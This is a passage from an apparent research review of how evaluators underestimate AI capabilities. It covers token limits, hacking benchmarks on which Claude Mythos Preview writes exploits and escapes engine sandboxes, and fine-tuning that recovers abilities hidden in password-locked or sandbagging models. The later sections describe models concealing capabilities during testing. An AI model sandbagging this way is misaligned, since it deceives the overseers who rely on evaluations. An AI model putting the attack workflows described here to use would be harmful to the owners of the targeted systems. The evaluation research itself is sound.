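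The gains in software engineering are small partly because some testers already allow large token budgets. AISI's companion post, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. A tester who chose a limit near the bottom of the usual range would have missed much of that improvement.

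On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. The models had no tools on HealthBench, so they could not check their answers in this way.

*AutoDataBench* (2026) provides separate evidence that checking takes time. It tests whether an agent can write tasks of suitable difficulty for training another model. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 0.184 with a limit of 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. The agent has to run the other model, look at the results and revise the task, because it cannot tell by reasoning alone how hard a task will be for that model.

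### Failures at the limit

Suppose a model would solve a task after 30 million tokens, but the tester stops it at 10 million. The tester records a failure, but has learned only that κ is greater than 10 million. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Similarly, when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, the researchers know that those patients survived at least until the end, but not how long they will live. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents and calls the limit on an agent's work a censoring time. A developer who treats a censored failure as proof of inability is assuming that the model would never have succeeded.

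Many attempts failed before using up their token budget. When models were told whether their answers were correct, 39% of failed attempts on TerminalBench had used up their tokens, but only about 1% of those on SWE-Bench Pro had. The others ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. Those attempts probably would not have succeeded with a larger budget, though they might have with a different prompt or tool.

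Token limits cut off the longest tasks first. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and compared the time a skilled person needs for each with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. Token use rose roughly in line with human time, or somewhat more slowly. A task that takes a person a minute took an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week's work took billions. The comparison covers only solved tasks, so it cannot show how many tokens the unsolved ones would need.

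The relationship is also loose, and it changes as models improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six hacking tasks that AISI estimates would each take an expert more than eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens.

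### A wrong verdict on The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack that begins with exploring a company's network and ends with stealing data from a protected database. Along the way, the attacker must steal passwords and move between machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

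A developer might use The Last Ones as a proxy task for Mythos Preview, with a limit of 10 million tokens. AISI's results suggest that every attempt would fail. If the developer made 100 attempts to be careful, the failures would put the success rate below about 3% at 95% confidence, as with 100 failed Skill-Mix combinations. The developer would then conclude that the model is too weak to take over a company network by itself.

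Those 100 attempts would use up to 1 billion tokens. AISI allowed the same total for its test of Mythos Preview but divided it into ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The model finished the attack in three attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version of the model finished it in six of ten. The developer's 3% would be a valid upper bound on success within 10 million tokens, but an inability argument needs a bound that holds for any budget an attacker might use. Making more attempts with the same limit would only have made the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

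In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues offer an explanation for why making more attempts is a poor substitute for allowing longer ones. They found that, on a logarithmic scale, the number of tokens a model needs to solve a particular task varies little between successful runs. If the token limit is well below that number, almost no attempt can succeed.

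### Why the error can grow with each new model

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model's score rose per tenfold increase in tokens, once the model had begun to solve tasks. They then tested whether newer models gained more, using a rank correlation that would be 1 if ranking the models by gain exactly matched their order of release. The correlation was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks they compared. Newer models differed mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, although AISI notes that they do worse than their predecessors on a minority of tasks.

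AISI also reports the effect as a change in 80% time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

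If the horizon doubles every four months when testers use the small budget, it will grow 8-fold in a year. With a trend 60% steeper, it would double every two and a half months and grow about 28-fold. A developer who kept the same small budget to compare models fairly would therefore underestimate each new model's horizon by more than the last.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the general pattern. In May 2026, the longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours, and only six were eight hours or longer. AISI said that without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do.

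The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a somewhat different account. In every release period it covers, performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and that number grew over time. But it found no consistent trend in how much models gain from each token. On this account, newer models benefit from large budgets because they keep improving for longer, even if each token helps no more than before. A fixed token limit would still become less adequate with each generation.

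### Limits of the evidence

McFadyen and colleagues used a single, simple scaffold to establish a lower bound on what larger budgets can achieve. Better tools might raise the scores or change where the curves level off. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because it rests on 12 public problems, each worth about 8 points, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

Telling a model whether its answers are correct makes the gains from a larger budget look bigger than they would be for many users. Someone who asks a model to solve an open problem cannot tell it when it has found the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Even the figure without feedback is generous, because an attempt counted as successful if any of its answers was right, and a user would have to work out which one. When the researchers counted only the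 first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some of those benchmarks.

Hackers often get this kind of feedback, but AISI expects larger budgets to help less where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. That would include much laboratory work, so the hacking results are a poor guide to how much a larger budget would help someone make a biological weapon.

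The Last Ones is also easier than a real attack on a well-protected company. It has no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. An attack that takes tens of millions of tokens may involve many actions, any of which could reveal the attacker on a monitored network, so a model that finishes the range may still fail against a defended target. But this does not help a developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous because it failed to finish the range at 10 million tokens.

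### When a flat curve supports an inability argument

A flat curve can support an inability argument only if it is flat at a low score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of what it could do, whereas Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already completing most of the attack.

The score should also stay low when testers spend the tokens differently. On HealthBench, longer attempts brought almost no improvement. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, the share solved rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4's curve was flat without correctness feedback but was still rising at the limit with it. A developer who had tried only the less successful set-up on either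 benchmark would have underestimated the model.

Testers also need enough attempts. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 attempts per condition. Even if none succeeded in the second half of the budget, the true rate of such late successes could be almost 5% (at 95% confidence, assuming independent attempts), which would be far too high for many safety cases.

How far the curve has to extend depends on how much an attacker would pay. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, a model that succeeds 5% of the time costs about $200 per success, which few serious criminals would find too expensive. The cost per success usually falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as attempts that will fail anyway run for longer. A developer could reasonably stop testing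 a little past the point where further attempts would cost an attacker more than the harm is worth to them, to allow for falling prices.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when a model stops solving new tasks as its budget grows. The budget would have to be set separately for each model, since on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the later ones. Jorgensen and colleagues' full test required five attempts at each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, but they found that 20 runs with a limit of 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. They also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. A developer could therefore use the short runs to learn that a new model is stronger than the last, but would still need the long ones to find out whether it can do a given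 dangerous task.

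## Claude Mythos Preview and what earlier models could already do

A model that fails a hacking test may lack the ability, or may have it but need a larger budget to show it. Claude Mythos Preview, which finished AISI's simulated network attack, raised the question of which was true of earlier models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in two skills: finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. An attacker who relies on an undiscovered flaw needs both. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI, reaches a different conclusion about each skill.

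### From two exploits to 181

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in February, more than all sources together had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) adds that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs found by the model, including the 22 flaws.

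Anthropic then asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the flaws. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic Claude Opus AI model discovers 22 Firefox bugs*. Anthropic concluded that the model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. But it warned that the gap was unlikely to last "very long", as quoted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news.

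The gap lasted about a month. In April 2026, Anthropic staff published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues), which reported that Opus 4.6 had generally succeeded close to 0% of the time in internal tests of exploit-writing. On the same Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

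According to Anthropic's system card for the model, it received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox and made five attempts from each group, or 250 in total. It had to work out which crashes were useful, pick one and build an exploit that copied a secret. If the 181 successes come from these 250 attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time.

But almost all of the 181 successful exploits used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed the crashes that came from those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. It exploited four different flaws overall, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The improvement was therefore mostly in how reliably the model could exploit a handful of flaws, which could still be dangerous because an attacker may need only one.

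Removing the two flaws also raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, another of the earlier models. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had recognised the two as the most promising and spent its attempts on them without success. With those gone, it explored the other flaws more thoroughly. A tester who used only the full set would therefore have slightly underestimated Sonnet 4.6.

The test was easier than a real attack because it imitated one part of Firefox without the browser's process sandbox and several other defences. The sandbox is meant to contain the damage when an attacker takes over that part.

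Carlini and colleagues saw a similar jump when they didn't give the models known flaws. They ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and used a five-level scale to grade the worst crash it could cause. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 caused many minor crashes, but each reached the third level only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the lowest two levels and took full control of ten fully patched programs.

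### What Anthropic's explanation leaves unproven

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also make the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, a developer could give a model a dangerous skill just by making it a better programmer.

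Outsiders cannot check the first part of this statement because Anthropic has not published the training data. Its truth also depends on what "explicitly" covers. A developer that never sets out to teach exploit-writing may still train on security articles, published exploits and programming exercises that involve memory errors. Mythos Preview had clearly seen some of this material, because it sometimes referred to other people's published walkthroughs when Anthropic asked it to exploit a set of known flaws in Linux.

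The second part is a causal claim, and Carlini and colleagues report no experiment that tests it. One test would be to train otherwise similar models with and without security material and compare their exploits. The system card offers some circumstantial support, since Anthropic's measure of general capability also rose faster than before with Mythos Preview, although the size of the change varied with the data and method. But a specific improvement in security could have happened alongside the general one.

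The statement also doesn't show whether the ability appeared suddenly, in the sense debated over BIG-bench results. Anthropic's models before Mythos Preview had a near-zero success rate on complete exploits, but they may have been improving steadily at the individual steps.

Neither account would much help a developer argue that its next model will be unable to write exploits. If general training produced the ability, avoiding security exercises will not prevent it. If security material in the training data produced it, Anthropic taught the skill unintentionally, and another developer could do the same.

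### ExploitBench: where earlier models stopped

Two academic benchmarks published in May 2026 show which steps the earlier models could complete. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and many other applications. It divides exploit-writing into 16 capabilities in five tiers, and an automatic grader checks each capability. The model has to reach the flawed code, trigger the flaw, gain some control inside the engine's sandbox, extend that control beyond the sandbox, and then run code of its choosing.

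Each model received a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and the engine's standard defences were on. It had three runs of up to 300 turns per flaw, a turn being one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a selection of the nine models reached each stage in at least one run:

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Control beyond the sandbox | Full code execution |
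|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Including results from a second condition, in which the software coached the models during the run, raises Mythos Preview's total from 18 to 21. The combined figure comes from another Anthropic report, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

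The eight models publicly available at the time could already produce many of the parts of an exploit. Together they gained some control inside the sandbox 54 times, but they extended it beyond the sandbox only twice and never ran their own code. Mythos Preview gained some control on 35 flaws, got beyond the sandbox on 21 of them, and finished the exploit on 18 of those 21. It differed from the earlier models mainly in its ability to join the later steps to the earlier ones.

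If this benchmark had existed in March, it would have given a developer some warning. Sonnet 4.6 scored zero on complete exploits but gained some control on about a quarter of the flaws, so it was close to the point where it would have to escape the sandbox. Those scores still would not have shown whether the next model would get past the sandbox or stop at the same place. Cheng and colleagues say that when they released Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough to measure it.

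Lee and Brumley think the public models didn't simply run out of turns, because they stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left. A model that stops early may still have given up on something it could do. The coached condition addresses this possibility by having the software urge models to continue when they stopped too soon. Coaching increased the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control from 13 to 22, but halved the number for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 16 to 8. No public model achieved full code execution with coaching.

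When Lee and Brumley replaced their own software with OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, GPT-5.5 completed one exploit, for $17.80. Cheng and colleagues report that the benchmark's public leaderboard later listed two exploits for one model other than Mythos Preview, using a proprietary scaffold. In the Naptime and InterCode-CTF experiments, most of the gain came from a better scaffold. On this benchmark, changing the scaffold added one or two exploits, while changing the model added 18.

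Even with equal numbers of turns, an average run with Mythos Preview cost $204, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Opus 4.7. The difference may come partly from price and partly from extra computation. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford several times as many runs with the cheaper models, but Lee and Brumley did not test whether the extra runs would have helped.

The experiment also showed that experts can underestimate a model. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed a plan for attacking one flaw and dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos Preview carried it out. A red team with the same expertise could have left that plan off its list of strategies, and an inability argument based on that list would not have covered it.

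### ExploitGym: 157 tasks against 15

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary applications and software libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model received an input that triggered the flaw and had to turn it into an exploit that retrieved a secret. In the main experiment, each model had one attempt of up to two hours, with several standard defences switched off. The researchers had access to versions of the models without the usual safety filters.

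They counted a success only if the model used the flaw it had been given. They also recorded how often it got the secret by any route, and then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on:

| Model | Succeeded with the assigned flaw | Got the secret by any route | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
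| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The best evidence that Opus 4.6's weakness was real is that extra time barely helped it. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six hours per task instead of two. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and then made almost no progress, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Anyone arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs to show that its score levels off at a low level, as Opus 4.6's did.

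Opus 4.7's lower score of 7 is much weaker evidence about its ability, because the newer model often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited and stopped. It spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. A developer who took the score as a sign of lower ability would have been misled by the model's tendency to stop early. In Cheng and colleagues' separate test on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview to exploit one of the contracts.

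The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also has some weaknesses. Anthropic helped to run both models, and Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions, whereas Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts. One file is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, but nobody has reported the result without it. Neither model had specialised tools for analysing flaws, and Wang and colleagues think such tools might have raised the scores. Some tasks may also be impossible. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that probably 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the required attack, so failure on the rest doesn't measure a model's ability.

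For a safety case, the number of secrets obtained by any route is more relevant than the number obtained through the assigned flaw, because an attacker can use whichever flaw works. By this measure, GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview, with 210 secrets to 226. Sometimes a model came across a more useful flaw while studying the assigned one. More rarely, it abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for another. A tester who checked only whether a model could exploit particular flaws would have missed the secrets it obtained through others.

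Turning on the defences stopped most of the exploits, including all of Opus 4.6's. The defences do not make the model less capable, though. Wang and colleagues warn against counting the current unreliability of such models among "durable safety guarantees".

According to the system card, outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control environment and did not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic described these results as a lower bound, because performance was still improving at the token limit. Epoch AI notes that the version released in April later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower is an AISI simulation and is probably the same industrial test.

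### Eight small models and one known flaw

Anthropic's claims about finding flaws were challenged more quickly. Carlini and colleagues had described thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. They used a simple scaffold that gave Mythos Preview a program, prompted it to find a security flaw, and had a second copy of the model check the report. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

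AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, tried some of these showcase examples on small, cheap models. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models tested recognised a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Fort concluded that the advantage lies more in the system around the model than in the model itself. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells such a system.

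AISLE gave the models only the function that contained the flaw, explained that it handled data from the network, and asked for security problems, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the right place among many files. Fort acknowledges that his tests did not cover this search and do not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves. He argues that a good scaffold can narrow the search. A scaffold could give a cheap model every function in turn, but this works only if the model can tell flawed code from sound code.

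A reader, Chase Brower, tested this by giving one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then gave six models both versions, three times each. All six found the flaw in the original every time. On the repaired version, they raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs. Three models were wrong every time, one was right once, one was right twice, and one was right every time.

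For those last three models, the report of a flaw carried no information, because they would have flagged either version. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. Running the model would cost almost nothing, but someone would have to check 667 reports to find the one real flaw. The rate of false alarms on ordinary code is probably lower, since a repaired function looks much like a flawed one, but AISLE did not measure it.

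The small models also gave conflicting answers about the subtler OpenBSD flaw. One, with 5.1 billion active parameters, worked out the whole explanation. Another, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

AISLE's record with its full system is better evidence than the eight-out-of-eight result. Fort says that since mid-2025 the company has used models from several developers to find more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including 15 in the encryption library OpenSSL. This shows that AI-assisted discovery was productive well before Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show how much of the work AISLE's experts did. Fort concedes that Mythos Preview is much better at building exploits. When he asked the small models how they would overcome a practical obstacle in the FreeBSD attack, none found Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed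 alternatives, but he did not test whether any would work.

### Older models in a purpose-built workflow

A workflow can deal with false alarms by making the model prove its claims. Niels Provos, a security researcher, described this approach on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. He had a personal interest in the OpenBSD flaw because he added the faulty code in 1998.

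Provos built a workflow in which one agent directs the search without reading the program. It sends other agents to study particular parts, and they record what they learn in a shared journal so each agent can start fresh without losing earlier results. The agents form a hypothesis by reading the code, then test it by running the code. They begin with a single function and move to the whole program only if they need to.

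Provos's first trial was a weak replication of Anthropic's result, because he knew the flaw was there and pointed the workflow at the right code. Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but did not demonstrate it. Opus 4.6 then reproduced the crash on a running system, with some manual steering from Provos. He used what he had learned to improve the workflow.

The later trials are more informative because nobody knew beforehand which flaws there were to find. Provos reports that the workflow found previously unreported flaws or significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. Opus 4.6 found a flaw in a media framework, though Provos had to help with the final demonstration. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used software library. It ran the whole search, and Provos then used the stronger Opus 4.7 to assess how serious the flaw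 was.

In ExploitGym, GLM 5.1 had exploited only 4 of 898 assigned flaws. The model was close to useless at writing exploits but could still find a serious flaw that people had missed for 18 years. A single score for "hacking" would not have separated its ability to find flaws from its ability to exploit them.

A search with the Claude models used about 10 million tokens and cost about $30 for Sonnet 4.6 or $150 for Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 used 27 million tokens on average but cost about as much as Sonnet. A tester who asked either model to look through a program once, with a small token budget, would probably have found much less. But the workflow could not make up for every weakness in a model, and a smaller version of Alibaba's Qwen could not run it at all.

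Provos is withholding the names of the projects and most of the technical details until the maintainers have dealt with the flaws, so other researchers cannot yet check his findings. He does not say how many searches found nothing. He also did not run Mythos Preview in the same workflow, so his results show what older models could do but not how much better Mythos Preview would have done.

### curl and the surge in reported flaws

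Mythos Preview was also tested on curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Curl's code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

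Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left to find. In that case even a much better model would have had a modest result, and that result would be weak evidence of how the models compare on code that nobody has examined so closely.

Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for its partners to search their software with Mythos Preview, and organisations that spend far more on searching will find more flaws even with an unchanged model.

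Separating the two effects would require giving the old and new models the same code and the same budget. The closest published comparison is Anthropic's own test on open-source programs, in which Mythos Preview caused roughly two to four times as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6 in the same number of attempts. This suggests that Mythos Preview is somewhat better at discovering flaws, but the attempts may not have cost the same, and causing a crash is only part of finding a flaw that matters.

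### Epoch's estimate of the two advances

Epoch AI could estimate progress in exploit-writing numerically. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and plotted the models' scores by release date. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

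Some people had judged the two models to be about equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Mythos Preview's advantage became clear on harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on a few new benchmarks, and Anthropic ran its own models on some of them.

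A developer who had relied on the trend would have expected a model this good at writing exploits around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using the limits of the interval, but it appeared in April. Any safeguards planned for the expected date would have come too late. The developer would still have been right to expect the inability to be temporary.

Epoch AI could not make a similar estimate for finding flaws, because every suitable benchmark was already saturated. In June 2026 it concluded that Mythos Preview was very capable, but that earlier models had been too, and that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was on a fixed budget. It thinks the clearest improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. These could matter a great deal in practice, since they reduce the work people have to do.

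The evidence supports Anthropic's March statement that Opus 4.6 was poor at writing exploits. Neither six hours per task nor the scaffolds researchers tried overcame this weakness, though nobody has published an attempt to fine-tune the model for exploit writing. But a claim that models of that generation could not find serious new flaws would have been wrong at the time. Older models could already do much of what looked new in Mythos Preview if someone built a suitable workflow and paid for enough searching.

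An attacker can also divide the work between models, as Anthropic did in the Firefox test, where Mythos Preview exploited flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. A cheap model could search widely and pass its findings to a stronger one. Before April, the cheap model's developer could have argued that the flaws the model found were of limited use to criminals who could not write exploits. That argument fails once those criminals can use a model that writes exploits, even though the cheap model has not changed.

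## Fine-tuning as a test of what a model cannot do

The most demanding way to check that Opus 4.6 could not write exploits would have been to train it to write them. Fine-tuning is the strongest way to address the elicitation gap. Instead of searching for the right prompt, testers train the model on the dangerous task or a proxy for it. If the model still fails, that is much stronger evidence of inability than failed prompts, because training directly adjusts the model's parameters towards successful answers.

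Clymer and colleagues prefer supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations, to reinforcement learning (RL). RL has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds, so continued failure after RL is weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

Even with good demonstrations, testers can't normally check whether fine-tuning reliably brings out what a model can do. If fine-tuning raises a score from 20% to 60%, the model's limit may be 60% or 90%, and testers can't tell which. Researchers have therefore made models with a known elicitation gap by hiding an ability they had already measured, then tested how much of it they could recover.

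### Abilities hidden behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then tried to reach that score without the password.

The researchers locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

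Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. It worked much less well when the demonstrations came from a subject the researchers had never locked.

Recovery also depended on the source of the demonstrations. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below its own score with the password, and adding more demonstrations did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for weapons and hacking abilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem gets worse as models improve, because once a model is better at a task than any available demonstrator, training it to imitate demonstrations may no longer show how good it is.

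Reinforcement learning (RL) needed only a way to recognise a correct answer, not demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code-fault tasks if the locked model was already right often enough. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at the problems. When the locked model produced random text, RL recovered nothing.

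A lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually shallow. To check this, the researchers trained very small models from scratch on an artificial task, applying a series of functions to numbers, and locked some of them from the start. Demonstrations still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as many as for models locked afterwards.

### The Elicitation Game and its successors

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Besides password-locked models, they tested a harder kind made by circuit-breaking, which trains both the model's internal representations and its answers to differ when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King,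 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities in these tests but steering failed, and on programming tasks only fine-tuning worked.

Le and colleagues then re-examined that ranking. They measured success as the share of the known gap that a method closes:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the accuracy lost to the lock on school science questions. A different form of steering recovered 94% to 101%. It sets the model's internal state to the value it has when the model answers honestly, while earlier steering methods only pushed the state in a chosen direction. Accuracy stayed low until that value crossed a threshold, then rose steeply. The lock therefore blocked the ability but left it intact, which may be why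 one demonstration can be enough to unlock it.

Results were much worse on Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken model, where their steering method did nothing useful and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. Yet with the password, the model still scored within 4 percentage points of the original. A tester without the password who fine-tuned this model would have seen it fail and wrongly concluded that it lacked the ability. Le and colleagues mention the fine-tuning failure only in passing, so a more determined attempt might have succeeded.

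Their steering method worked best with examples of the unlocked model's behaviour, and a version that used no password recovered only about 28%. Real testers have no password, so results that depend on one are weak evidence of what those testers would find. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tackles the same difficulty by writing the beginning of the model's answer for it and using the partly recovered performance as a guide.

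### A hacking ability that the testers missed

The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI tried fine-tuning under more realistic conditions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging, or concealing what they could do. Two of the five were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B.

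Prompting the models and reading their transcripts failed badly, partly because one locked model had learned to imitate a weaker model. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task fully restored the hidden performance of both locked models, but the testers discovered this for only one of them during the game.

The other model, Oak, hid its ability on a single test, the InterCode-CTF hacking tasks. The testers ran out of time to set up training on tasks that involve tools, so they trained Oak on general reasoning and programming instead. Its hacking score did not improve, and they judged it harmless. Afterwards, the researchers found that one hacking demonstration would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points.

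The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning added far more than the researchers had hidden. The password score was therefore not the limit of what the model could do, even though the model was built to have a known gap. Training also improved some of the harmless models. That made sandbagging harder to identify, but an inability argument depends on how high a model can score, whatever the reason for its low initial score.

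### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most thorough real-world use of this method came in August 2025, when OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Anyone could retrain the model, so tests of the released version alone would have been poor evidence of what attackers could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the role of an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

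The team first made a version of the model that no longer refused harmful requests, then used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to improve it separately at biology and hacking. They trained it in biology on expert questions and on laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes, giving it a web browser for both, and in hacking on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

Biology scores rose substantially after retraining. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. A developer who took the zero as a sign of inability would have badly underestimated the model. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

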